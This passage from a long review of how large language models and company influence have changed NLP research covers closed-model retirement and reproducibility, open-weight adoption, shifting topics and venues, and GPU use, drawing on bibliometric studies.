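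Using a company's model also means accepting decisions that the company made for its own reasons. The company chooses the training text, how words are split into tokens and how much text the model can take in at once. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so a student who used it to study contracts had to cut them into pieces, and the model could not connect a clause with a definition twenty pages earlier. Google pretrained the original BERT only on English, so a student working on Hindi needed a different model. With an LLM, the company also makes choices in post-training, such as which requests the model refuses and what tone it takes.

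Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that companies have captured the field, by which they mean using their influence to change the direction or findings of research. Proof would require evidence that academics would have asked different questions without company models. Aitken and colleagues suggest comparing areas of NLP where companies are very active with areas where they are mostly absent.

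### The scientific cost of closed models

In 2020, researchers argued over "API science", mostly about experiments they expected to go wrong. Many of the problems they expected have since appeared in published work.

The oldest problem is that outsiders don't know what a closed model was trained on. If 300 of the 1,000 questions in a test were in the training text, a model that has memorized those 300 and can answer 60 per cent of the rest scores 72 per cent. A researcher who can't search the training text can't correct that score. She can write new questions, but she has to send them to the company to test the model, and they may end up in the next model's training text unless the company's terms rule this out.

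A company can also change a model without changing its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent. If a paper gives only the name GPT-4, readers don't know which version produced the results, and a group that gets a different answer can't tell whether the original work contained a mistake.

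Finally, companies retire old models because keeping them available costs money. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the NLP literature this affects. They had an open-weight model read 74,029 papers in the ACL Anthology from 2018 to June 2026 and list every model that each paper's authors had run. Then they looked up the retirement dates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish. In a hand check of 100 papers, the lists were about 95 per cent accurate.

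Almost half of the papers since 2023 used a closed model from one of the three companies. Over the whole period 20,575 papers did, and 95 per cent of these used one from OpenAI. By June 2026, many of the models were on their way out or gone:

| Papers that used a closed model from the three companies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,575 | 100% |
| At least one of the models was deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
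| At least one had been shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| All of them had been shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

A deprecated model is one whose retirement the company has announced. It may still work for months, so the second row is mainly a forecast of the third. The last row counts the papers for which nobody can repeat any of the closed-model experiments through an official service. It is much smaller than the third because researchers often test several models in one paper. The audit doesn't record what each model was used for. If a retired model only labelled data and the researchers published the labels, other groups can still use them. But if the paper was about the model's behaviour, nobody can check its findings on new examples.

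Incomplete reporting makes this worse. Dong and colleagues found that only 14 per cent of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. For many of the others, they had to assign retirement dates by family name, such as "GPT-4", and they could not match nearly 30 per cent to any date. They also cite an audit of software-engineering research in which Florian Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce studies that relied on OpenAI's models and could not fully reproduce any of them. Retired versions were one of several causes.

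A government can suspend access too, as the US government did with Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026. Companies also block requests that their filters flag as dangerous, which could, for example, stop a research group from using a model to extract facts from papers about viruses.

Dong and colleagues propose that authors report the exact version of each hosted model, how they accessed it, whether the company has scheduled its retirement, and roughly what they spent. None of the four existing checklists that Dong's team examined covers retirement. Authors would also have to plan for the model's disappearance. They could publish its raw outputs, repeat the experiment on a named open-weight model, or state that exact replication will be impossible. Publishing the outputs would cost little and would let others check the analysis, but not try the model on anything new. The researchers also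 warn reviewers not to hold low spending against a paper.

### What free and open-weight models change

Academics may well gain more from companies than they lose. Google paid to pretrain BERT and then gave it away. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software that many academics use to train models, came from Meta and Google and are also free. Thompson told Eastwood that companies' ability to do AI research better "isn't something to vilify", since it leads to cheaper and better products.

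Access to large models has also spread. Dong and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 when every institution accounts for an equal share of use and close to 1 when one institution accounts for nearly all of it. For closed models, the index fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026, close to the 0.81 for BERT and its relatives. Some of that fall was inevitable, because only a few groups could use GPT-3 when it was new. But for open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters, which need several large GPUs, the index was still 0.90.

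Work with companies also tends to attract citations. *Who is leading in AI?*, a 2023 analysis of company research, cites as one sign of companies' outsized influence a finding that AI papers with company authors get about twice as many citations as those without. In NLP, Abdalla and colleagues divided each paper's citations by its age and found a median of 8.0 a year for Meta, 3.2 for Stanford and 2.1 for Carnegie Mellon. Microsoft's median was 2.8, below Stanford's, so company papers don't always do better. Companies may also choose strong academics and popular topics, so adding a company co-author wouldn't necessarily double a paper's citations.

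Open-weight models deal with retirement most directly. Once a group has downloaded one, the developer can't change it or switch it off. By 2024 these models had overtaken closed ones at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, according to Dong and colleagues. The table gives the share of main-conference papers that used each type at least once:

| Year | Closed LLMs | Open-weight LLMs | BERT-era models |
|---|---|---|---|
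| 2023 | 33% | 23% | 82% |
| 2024 | 62% | 67% | 59% |
| 2025 | 65% | 82% | 44% |
| 2026 (to June) | 65% | 88% | 31% |

Open-weight models have mostly replaced BERT and its relatives. The share of papers using closed models hasn't fallen, so many researchers now use both types in the same paper.

The open-weight models also come mainly from companies. Meta's appear in about two thirds of the papers that use open-weight models, followed by those of Alibaba, the French company Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. A company can stop releasing new models at any time. Most developers also keep their training data secret, so the contamination problem remains unless the model is fully open.

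Running the models also takes hardware. The most popular sizes are 7 and 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a $1,300 desktop GPU. Even so, Dong and colleagues found that open-weight models were more common in papers from richer countries. In each year from 2023 to 2025, a country where the share of papers using them was 10 percentage points higher had a GDP per person 20 to 33 per cent higher on average. The link was weaker for closed models, probably because research groups can pay for those by the token and don't need their own GPUs.

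An open-weight model can also stay available long after researchers have lost interest in it. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) followed 62 models through about 108,500 papers that cite them, from many fields of science, and used a language model to identify which papers had used the models rather than only cited them. Use typically rose after release, peaked and then fell. It peaked about four years after release for models from 2019 and after two years for those from 2022. With each later release year, the time to the peak was 27 per cent shorter, and the lifespan, which Trišović defines as the time that use stays above half its peak, was 23 per cent shorter. At that rate, if models from one year last four years, those released three years later last about 1.8 years, much less time than a doctorate usually takes.

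The trend may be less steep than it looks. The counts end in 2025, so a model from 2023 could not have shown a peak after four years, and its estimate depends on as few as three annual figures. The result held when Trišović included only models above a certain age, which makes it more credible. She also found that the year of release predicted a model's lifespan better than whether its weights were open. A student who builds a dissertation on an open-weight model can always rerun the experiments, but reviewers may ask for a newer model before the student graduates.

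### How similar academic and company research has become

If academics use the same models as companies and often work with the same people, their research may come to resemble company research. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 17,783 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2000 and 2022. They trained a model to find the names of methods, tools, datasets and metrics in each paper. For each year, they counted how often academic papers and company papers mentioned each name, then compared the two sets of counts using cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 if both groups mention the names in the same proportions and 0 if they have no names in common.

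Take a field with only two methods, BERT and an older network called the LSTM. If academics mention them 60 and 40 times and companies 80 and 20 times, the similarity is

(60 × 80 + 40 × 20) / (√(60² + 40²) × √(80² + 20²)) = 0.94.

If companies mention them 10 and 90 times instead, it drops to 0.64.

Similarity rose slowly for most of the period and much faster from 2018, as pretrained models spread. A second measure, based on the meaning of titles and abstracts, showed a similar pattern. Research also became outdated more quickly after 2018, and papers only three years apart had noticeably less in common than before.

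Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that academics and companies are adapting to each other. The score would look much the same if academics were only following companies, because it measures how close the two groups are, not which of them moved. The count of names would also rise if both groups used BERT for unrelated purposes, such as companies for search queries and academics for medieval charters, although comparing titles and abstracts should reveal some of these differences.

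In 2022, academic papers, company papers and joint papers all still took more than half of their references from academic work, but the share going to company work had grown since 2013. Zhao and colleagues also looked at 512 academic papers that mentioned hardware such as GPUs, which they took as a sign of heavy computing. These papers cited less academic work than other academic papers of similar date, team size and number of references. Even before ChatGPT, academics therefore seem to have drawn less on each other's work where research needed the most compute.

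## What NLP papers are about now

By 2022 academics and companies were writing about much the same methods. Over the next three years, large language models went from a minor topic at NLP conferences to the main one. For *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) labelled 80,814 papers by topic, from ACL and four other conferences between 2017 and 2025. At ACL, papers labelled "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Those labelled "neural machine translation" peaked at 64 in 2019 and then levelled off.

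### Counting papers by topic

When a conference grows, a topic with a steady number of papers makes up a smaller share of the total. Khanbayov and Kurban count 1,448 ACL papers in 2019 and 4,547 in 2025. If 64 papers had been about neural machine translation in each of those years, the topic's share would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.4 per cent. That would be a relative decline, as opposed to an absolute decline, in which researchers write fewer papers on the topic.

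The counts also depend on how the labels are chosen. Khanbayov and Kurban's program took phrases from each paper's title and any author keywords, then used BERT to pick the phrases closest in meaning to the whole paper. A title like "Does GPT-4 get the joke?" doesn't contain the phrase "large language models", so the program could easily miss that paper. It also treated "large language model" and "large language models" as different topics, even within a single conference. Across all five conferences in 2025, 1,296 papers had the plural label, but 3,720 had a keyword containing "language model".

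Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, searched titles and abstracts for 90 terms connected with LLMs and found at least one in 28 per cent of papers from ACL 2022 and 77 per cent of those from ACL 2024. The 77 per cent is probably somewhat high, because the list includes words such as "benchmarking" that also turn up in papers on other subjects. But Khanbayov and Kurban's label covers only about 10 per cent of ACL papers even in 2025, which is far too low as an estimate of how many involve LLMs.

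Khanbayov and Kurban count 3,113 papers for ACL 2023, while Kostikova and colleagues count 1,977. Khanbayov and Kurban say they used only main-conference papers, but their set probably includes workshop papers or other material from the meeting, so percentages based on it are rough.

### What shrank

Because an abstract may mention a topic such as parsing only as background, Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Inspector*, tried to count only what each paper contributed. They had a language model break abstracts into claims about new methods, data or findings, and then grouped similar claims into topics. They used 748 main-conference papers from EMNLP for each year from 2020 to 2025. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 136 claims, and each judged more than 90 per cent of them sound.

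Parsing almost disappeared, falling from 5.1 per cent of papers in 2020 (38 papers in the sample) to 1.6 per cent in 2022 and 0.1 per cent in 2025 (one paper in the sample). Even if EMNLP had become five times larger, that rate would give only about five parsing papers, so the number of parsing papers fell as well as their share. Machine translation, dialogue and question answering each lost about four percentage points, though the conference's growth may have offset much of the loss in the number of papers on those topics.

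Some parsing research continues under other headings. Karimov and colleagues found the remaining claims about parsing scattered among other topics or outside any topic. For example, someone who used to build parsers might now test whether an LLM tracks grammatical structure, and the program would probably not file that paper under parsing. Karimov's team also warn that the drop in parsing papers doesn't mean parsing is solved.

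Named-entity recognition, or finding the names of people, places and organizations in a text, seems to have declined only in relative terms. Khanbayov and Kurban describe its yearly count at ACL as low and stable. It remains more common at COLING, another NLP conference, than at ACL, as does work on sentiment towards particular features of a product. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026) reports that the number of Arabic NLP papers on sentiment rose sharply until about 2022 or 2023 and then fell slightly. It suggests that LLMs reduced the need for specialized sentiment models, which is plausible, though the count alone can't establish it.

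### What grew

Khanbayov and Kurban list topics that took off across their five conferences between 2023 and 2025. These are some of them:

| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0 | 47 | 216 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 1 | 22 | 97 |
| LLMs that also handle images or sound | 0 | 12 | 67 |
| LLM agents | 1 | 12 | 51 |
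| All papers | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a network has learned. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer from a company's files or recent news.

All of these topics grew much faster than the conferences, but Khanbayov and Kurban chose them for their fast growth, so they aren't typical. The zero for reasoning is an artefact of the labels, since researchers were publishing on reasoning well before 2024. Karimov and colleagues used a different method and also found growth at EMNLP. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of papers on agents rose about tenfold, and the share in the main retrieval topic rose from 0.7 to 3.3 per cent.

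Many researchers now study what LLMs get wrong. Kostikova and colleagues found that by early 2025, more than 30 per cent of LLM papers discussed the models' limitations. Reasoning failures were the most common subject, and others included hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), bias and security. The mix of subjects changed little at conferences, but among preprints, which researchers post online before or without peer review, it shifted towards security and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend).

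NLP researchers can lose their old tasks and still have plenty to study. For example, a group that once built a summarization system can now study when an LLM's summaries contain made-up facts.

### New authors

Many people writing about LLMs had never published in NLP. For *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2023), Movva, Balachandar and colleagues collected 16,979 papers about language models posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2018 and September 2023. In 2023, 49.5 per cent of the first authors had no earlier NLP paper on the server, up from 41 per cent in 2022. Among last authors, who are often the senior researchers, the share rose from 29 to 39 per cent.

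Of the 2,746 new first authors in 2023, 57 per cent had already posted a paper in another field, most often computer vision or machine learning. The rest had no earlier paper on the server, so some may have been NLP students publishing for the first time. Since about half of all first authors were new, a little over a quarter had clearly come from other fields by this count.

The newcomers tended to apply LLMs to problems from their home fields, such as software or security, while experienced NLP researchers wrote more about how the models work and how to evaluate them. Work on social effects grew fastest. LLM papers rose from 0.8 per cent of the server's Computers and Society section before 2023 to 16 per cent in 2023, and many were about education, law or ethics. In the section for language research, their share rose from 29 to 55 per cent.

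The combined share of LLM papers from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3 per cent before 2023 to 13.0 per cent in 2023, and Google's own share nearly halved. Universities in Asia gained the most. Movva and colleagues describe the large companies as publishing less, but their figures are shares of a fast-growing total, so the number of papers may not have fallen. Movva and colleagues also found that papers written jointly by academics and companies mostly dealt with the topics companies favoured, so a falling share of papers doesn't mean that companies had less influence on what people studied.

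### Which institutions work on declining topics

Groups with less funding seem to have stayed longer with the older topics. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Tracing Research Inequality in NLP*, Liang and Yu sorted ACL Anthology papers from 2010 to 2022 by topic. For each year, they divided a topic's share of that year's papers by its share in all earlier years. If text generation made up 2 per cent of papers before 2018 and 4 per cent in 2018, its ratio for 2018 would be 2. A ratio above 1 means the topic was becoming more common.

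Papers from teams at the best-resourced tenth of institutions had higher ratios on average than papers from other teams. The other teams published relatively more on declining topics such as parsing, translation and grammar correction, and this pattern held in 2016, 2018 and 2020.

The main weakness of Liang and Yu's study is its measure of resources. They had spending figures only for American universities, so they trained a program to estimate spending from publication records and applied it to every institution, including companies and universities abroad. The program explained about 41 per cent of the variation in spending among universities kept out of its training. It relied heavily on how many papers an institution published and how often others cited them. The "high-resource" group is therefore partly a list of large, well-cited institutions, which might choose fashionable topics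 regardless of their spending. The difference is statistically significant, but even a small difference can be significant in a sample of tens of thousands of papers.

Liang and Yu say that NLP research began to shift away from parsing and translation in 2016, and they attribute the shift to large language models. But the transformer came out in 2017 and BERT in 2018, so something else must have started the shift, perhaps earlier neural networks.

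Liang and Yu also looked at why papers cited each other. In 2010, about a third of less-resourced teams' citations to better-resourced teams were for using a method, dataset or tool. That share fell by about 0.6 percentage points a year, faster than in the Anthology as a whole. Liang and Yu take this as a sign that poorer groups can no longer build on the leading work. The share could also have fallen because authors cite more papers as background. A group that uses BERT in every project may add ten background references for each one to BERT.

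### Machine translation

Translation shows how LLMs can take over a task without ending research on it. In the main competition, held at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, entrants run their systems on new texts and submit the translations for scoring. For years, most entries were networks trained specifically to translate.

The titles of the organizers' reports on the WMT machine translation competition give some idea of the change. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites the 2023 report as "LLMs are here but not quite there yet". *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) has the subtitle "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet", and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) has "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". For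 the 2025 competition, Kocmi and colleagues used more complex source texts, gave systems whole documents to translate and had professionals mark the errors.

By 2026 the organizers were designing WMT's general translation task with LLMs in mind. WMT (2026) considered asking systems to follow a glossary, adopt a formal or informal tone, preserve a data file's format, and carry a writer's "yuhuuuuuu" over into the other language. A traditional translation network takes in a sentence and cannot receive such instructions. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, a message to participants, Kocmi (2026) said that traditional systems could still take part.

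*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) shows what an academic translation group now does. The University of Amsterdam group prompts an LLM to translate a passage and then refine the result repeatedly, which produces a pool of candidates. An LLM then compares every pair of candidates, and the group submits the winner. With eight candidates, that takes 28 comparisons per passage. In tests on the previous year's texts, comparing pairs worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. The group used the same approach for all 23 translation directions, whereas an older system might have needed a different set of translated sentences for each one.

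Researchers still build specialized translation models, such as the new multilingual family presented in *Hy-MT3* (2026). One task at WMT 2026 tested whether it is better to shrink a general LLM or to start from a different model with fewer than 20 billion parameters, which could be a specialized one (Gowda, 2026). Researchers also apply LLM techniques to specialized models. One paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* adapts an LLM post-training method to train a translation network to prefer translations that a quality-scoring model rates highly. The network improved in all its languages, even when the researchers applied the method to only some of them.

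WMT, the machine translation conference, publishes its own proceedings, which counts of EMNLP or ACL papers can leave out. Translation's falling share of EMNLP papers therefore overstates how much the subject has shrunk.

### Which languages researchers study

Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026), in *Beyond Good Intentions*, read the abstracts and introductions of 100 papers on multilingual NLP and languages with little digital text. In 55 per cent of them, researchers said they aimed to serve a particular community, and in 48 per cent to reduce inequality. But they more often produced a dataset or a benchmark, and they seldom showed how it would reach the people it was meant for. A question-answering benchmark in Quechua, for example, may help researchers but doesn't by itself give Quechua speakers anything they can use.

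The sample probably exaggerates the problem. Ousidhoum and colleagues started from well-known papers and added others by searching for words such as "revival" and "decolonization", so they were likely to find big claims. Two of the researchers did all the labelling. The team also points out that authors may make such claims because reviewers expect more justification for work on languages other than English.

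NLP papers on English usually don't have to justify their choice of language, or even mention it. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) recorded which languages NLP papers studied, and needed a rule for those that named no language but used well-known English datasets. It counted them as papers on English. A student working on Tibetan, by contrast, would be expected to put the language in the title.

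Research on Tibetan differs from the work at EMNLP. *Towards the Roof of the World* (2026) lists 140 publications on Tibetan languages since 2004, including 41 on multilingual methods and 40 on resources and evaluation. None are on LLM agents, dialogue systems or ethics. The search covered only two databases, so it may have missed some, but researchers evidently still spend much of their time on the kinds of datasets that English has had for decades. African-language research also began with basic topics. The earliest, from 2005, included parsing and word structure, according to *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025). The survey counts about 1,900 authors, of whom only 52 had written more than ten papers.

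Large multilingual models have helped NLP cover more languages. Because one model shares its parameters among many languages, it can apply some of what it learns from Spanish to a related language with far less text. The translation systems cited in *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) went from covering 200 languages to 1,600 by 2026. The survey of Arabic NLP attributes part of the rapid growth in papers on speech recognition and translation to better and more widely available pretrained models.

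But a model can work badly in a language it is listed as supporting. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, by Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, reported persistent problems with reasoning and writing text in a 2025 test of LLMs in 30 languages. Thirty is a small fraction of 1,600, and there may be no test for many of the other languages. The Nheengatu paper describes a translation system and text collection that its team built for the language, which is spoken in the Amazon.

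### Has research narrowed?

If most papers are about LLMs, the field may have become narrower, but that depends on what one means by narrow. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used three types of measure. One is concentration, which they calculated in one version as the sum of the squared shares of all topics:

Σ pᵢ²

A higher value means that fewer topics dominate. Another is the total distance between topics, where topics that rarely appear in the same papers count as far apart. It ignores how many papers each topic has. The last, the Rao-Stirling index, combines shares and distances:

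Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over all pairs. Here are three made-up conferences, each with four topics:

| Conference | Concentration | Total distance | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, translation, speech and dialogue, 25% each, all 0.8 apart | 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| The same topics, but 85% on dialogue and 5% on each of the others | 0.73 | 2.4 | 0.22 |
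| Prompting, agents, retrieval and LLM evaluation, 25% each, all 0.2 apart | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

If diversity is measured only by how concentrated papers are in a few topics, the LLM conference is as diverse as the one with four older tasks. Another measure adds up the distances between topics, but that total stays the same even if nearly all the papers are about dialogue, as long as someone still works on parsing.

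Klinger and colleagues applied these measures to AI preprints up to August 2020. Diversity, measured by concentration and the Rao-Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Total distance levelled off earlier in most versions. The results were similar when they changed how they selected papers or identified topics, though in some of these tests diversity fell slightly at the end. These results are good evidence that diversity stopped growing but much weaker evidence that it shrank.

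They also compared samples of 1,000 papers from each group and found that papers with company authors covered a narrower range than other papers. But some of the best-known universities, including Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, were among the narrowest institutions for their size, along with Google and Microsoft. The estimates for single institutions are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, it is misleading to simply contrast broad universities with narrow companies.

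More recent data show computer-science papers becoming more alike. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from five disciplines between 2015 and 2025. They compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers, using a distance that is 0 if two papers use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they share none. In computer science, the average distance fell at a nearly constant rate, slowing slightly after 2021. In mathematics and physics, it barely changed.

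Computer-science papers were already becoming more similar by 2015, so ChatGPT can't have started the trend. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning, and later on generative AI. Part of it may also come from the way people write. The researchers found that much of the growing similarity in biomedical papers came from standard wording on matters such as licences and authors' roles. The share of computer-science papers that follow a standard sequence of seven sections has also risen, from 1 to 19 per cent.

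The falling distance in computer science doesn't necessarily contradict Klinger and colleagues, who found rising or steady diversity within AI during some of the same years. AI grew much faster than other research on the server. If more computer scientists move into AI, papers across computer science will have more in common even if AI stays as varied as before.

Neither study looks at NLP separately. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the five largest topics took up a growing share of ACL papers. But *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) sorted NLP papers from an earlier and a later period into 70 topics and found that 39 of them, with 62 per cent of the papers, were split fairly evenly between the periods. Every topic had papers from both periods. Counts from NLP conferences also miss a growing part of the field's work. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP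 Conferences* (2026), the share of NLP researchers' papers that appeared at these conferences fell from about 80 per cent to 63 per cent by 2025.

NLP methods have clearly narrowed, since most researchers now work with the same kind of model, but it is much less clear that their questions have narrowed too. One paper might use an LLM to translate Nheengatu, and another might test whether an LLM gives safe medical advice. A program that searches for the phrase "large language model" would put both under the same topic.

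## Where NLP is published and whether compute buys influence

The average established NLP researcher published about 4 per cent of their papers at general machine-learning conferences in 2015 and 31 per cent in 2025. David Jurgens of the University of Michigan measured this shift in *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences*, using 63,132 NLP papers from 2010 to 2026.

He started with 141,710 papers from 23 conferences and journals, then used a language model to classify whether each was about NLP. The model was given the title and abstract but not the venue. In a hand-checked sample, 94 per cent of the papers it selected from NLP venues were about NLP, compared with 79 per cent of those from general machine-learning venues. It tended to include general methods from the machine-learning venues that only used a language model as a test case, so the growth at those venues is probably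 somewhat overstated.

### Following 4,181 researchers

NLP papers at the general machine-learning conferences increased about twentyfold in a decade, while output at the NLP conferences increased ninefold. The general conferences' share of the field would therefore have grown even if no individual researcher had changed where they published. To separate this growth from researchers changing venues, Jurgens followed 4,181 people. Each had published at least three NLP papers between 2015 and 2020, worked mainly on NLP in those years, and published at least one NLP paper since.

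For each person, he calculated the share of papers at each type of venue in 2015–2020 and again in 2021–2026, and took the difference. Someone who went from 8 main-conference papers out of 10 to 10 out of 20 would score −30 points. He then averaged the scores, giving every author equal weight. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Type of venue | All the author's papers | Papers with the author listed first or last |
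|---|---|---|
| NLP conferences, main programme | −19.2 | −21.0 |
| Findings | +14.8 | +12.0 |
| NLP workshops and resource conferences | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| NLP journals | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| General machine learning | +8.6 | +5.6 |
| General AI (AAAI and IJCAI) | −4.6 | −4.8 |

Much of the 19-point drop comes from the creation of Findings in 2020. If an author publishes four main-conference papers a year and then starts publishing two Findings papers as well, their main-conference share falls from 100 per cent to 67 per cent, even though they publish as many main-conference papers as before. The share at all NLP venues combined fell by 9.0 points.

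The column totals are also a problem. A gain at one type of venue has to be a loss at another, so each column should add up to zero, but the first adds up to −4.9 and the second to −13.4. Jurgens doesn't explain why. Perhaps authors with no papers of the relevant kind in the later period scored zero for every venue. In that case, some of the apparent move away from NLP conferences is people publishing less. The evidence is also weak for Jurgens's suggestion that authors are strategically moving the papers they control most. NLP venues did lose more ground in the second column, but general machine learning venues also gained less there.

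The shift was about the same at every career stage but varied with how often others cited an author's work. The share at NLP venues fell by 13.0 points among the least-cited quarter of authors and by 4.7 points among the most-cited quarter.

Jurgens's group of general machine-learning venues includes COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling, which began in 2024. Publishing there is hardly a move away from language research. But COLM contributed only 717 papers to the data, compared with 9,705 NLP papers from the whole group, so it can't explain most of the rise.

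### Did the topics move or the authors?

A researcher might publish more at NeurIPS because she has taken up a subject usually published there, or because she now sends the same kind of work to a different venue. Jurgens used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard method from labour economics, to estimate how much each change contributed.

Suppose a research group writes 80 per cent of its papers on translation and 20 per cent on training language models. It sends 5 per cent of the translation papers and 30 per cent of the training papers to machine-learning conferences, or 10 per cent of all its papers. Later it divides its papers evenly between the two topics and sends 50 per cent of the training papers to those conferences, but still only 5 per cent of the translation papers. The total rises to 27.5 per cent.

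The effect of topics is each topic's change in share times its average rate of going to machine-learning conferences, summed over the topics. This is −0.30 × 0.05 for translation plus 0.30 × 0.40 for training, or 10.5 points. The effect of habit is the change in each topic's rate times its average share. Only the rate for training papers changed, so this is 0.20 × 0.35, or 7 points. The two effects add up to the full 17.5 points.

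Jurgens ran this calculation with two sets of topics. Habit accounted for 58 per cent of the gain at machine-learning venues when he used subfields from the database OpenAlex, and 49 per cent when he used 50 topics that a program found by grouping similar abstracts. He concludes that habit drove most of the gain, but the second result is closer to an even split. The OpenAlex subfields are also very broad. About 74 per cent of the papers fall into "Artificial Intelligence", so a researcher who gave up parsing for LLM reasoning might not count as having changed topic.

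Under both schemes, changes of topic were clearly the main cause of the decline at NLP venues. Researchers moved into topics that already appeared less often at NLP conferences. Among the ten largest topics with a substantial presence at those venues, only two, both about LLMs, themselves became less likely to appear there. Translation, summarization and question answering held steady or became more concentrated at NLP venues.

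### Where new researchers start

Jurgens also examined 3,568 people who first published an NLP paper as first author between 2019 and 2024 and went on to publish at least three. Of those who started in 2019, 84 per cent published most of their first three papers at NLP venues, compared with 74 per cent of those who started in 2024. The share who published most of them at general machine-learning venues rose from 5 to 21 per cent.

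In a second group of 1,228 doctoral students, the odds of starting at NLP venues fell by about 11 per cent with each later starting year, even after Jurgens allowed for supervisors' publication records. Students whose supervisors had published mainly on NLP were more likely to start at NLP venues, but he could identify a supervisor's record for only 31 per cent of the students. The most recent starters are also an unusual group, because someone who began in 2024 had at most about two years to publish three papers as first author.

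### A paper at NeurIPS and its twin at ACL

One reason to submit an NLP paper to a machine-learning conference is that papers there get more citations. Jurgens matched each NLP paper at a general machine-learning venue with the three papers from NLP venues in the same year whose titles and abstracts were closest to it in meaning. The papers at machine-learning venues had about 75 per cent more citations than their matches.

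Fame is unlikely to explain the difference in citations, even if well-known researchers prefer NeurIPS and are cited wherever they publish. Jurgens took 4,015 authors who had published at both kinds of venue and compared each author's machine-learning papers with the same author's most similar NLP-venue papers. The difference grew to 118 per cent.

Both estimates assume that two papers on similar topics would have attracted equal attention at the same venue. Someone with two papers on prompting may well send the better one to ICLR, and this would not be visible in the titles and abstracts. The NLP papers also include those published in Findings, so some of the matched papers had probably not been accepted to the main programme. Both problems would make the gain look too large. Jurgens does not claim that moving a given paper to a machine-learning conference would raise its citations. A stronger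 test would compare papers that ICLR narrowly accepted with papers that ICLR narrowly rejected and an NLP conference then accepted.

A doctoral student looking for a job may not care much about this distinction, because she and a hiring committee can both see that papers at NeurIPS have more citations.

### How much hardware NLP papers use

If citations depend partly on the venue, they might also depend on the size of the machine. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 main-conference papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2020 and 2025. They had a language model search the full text for the type and number of GPUs, and calculated each paper's GPU capability as

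capability = max (n × p)

Here n is the number of GPUs of one type and p is that type's rated speed in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. If a paper lists several set-ups, only the most powerful counts. An A100 is rated at 312 TFLOP/s, so a paper whose authors used eight A100s for training and two for testing has a capability of 2,496.

Median computing capability rose from about 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025. The 2025 figure is exactly that of four A100s, and the typical academic in the Brown University survey could also use four GPUs. Most of the increase came from newer chips and from machines with three to eight GPUs. Only 11.7 per cent of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. Papers with a company author had 85 per cent higher capability than others, after allowing for year, topic and conference.

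This measures the size of the machine, not how long it ran. A student who borrows eight A100s for an afternoon gets the same score as a team that uses them continuously for six months. Chen and colleagues considered measuring the amount of computing done, but when they checked 240 papers that named a GPU, only 38 per cent included any information about it, such as running time or number of runs.

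### What a bigger machine goes with

Between 2020 and 2023, the top 20 per cent of papers by GPU capability accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the total capability each year. They received 27 to 32 per cent of the citations and 20 to 33 per cent of the paper awards.

The fifth of papers with the most hardware got 27 to 32 per cent of the citations, or roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as many each, on average, as the rest. If hardware had nothing to do with citations, they would have got about 20 per cent. Their 84 per cent share of the hardware mainly reflects how unequally it is distributed, since one group with 512 GPUs has as many as 128 groups with four.

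Most papers that used a lot of hardware still didn't become highly cited. Of the papers in the top fifth by hardware capability, 14.5 per cent reached the top tenth by citations, compared with 9.1 per cent of the others. At those rates, about seven in ten of the highly cited papers came from outside that top fifth.

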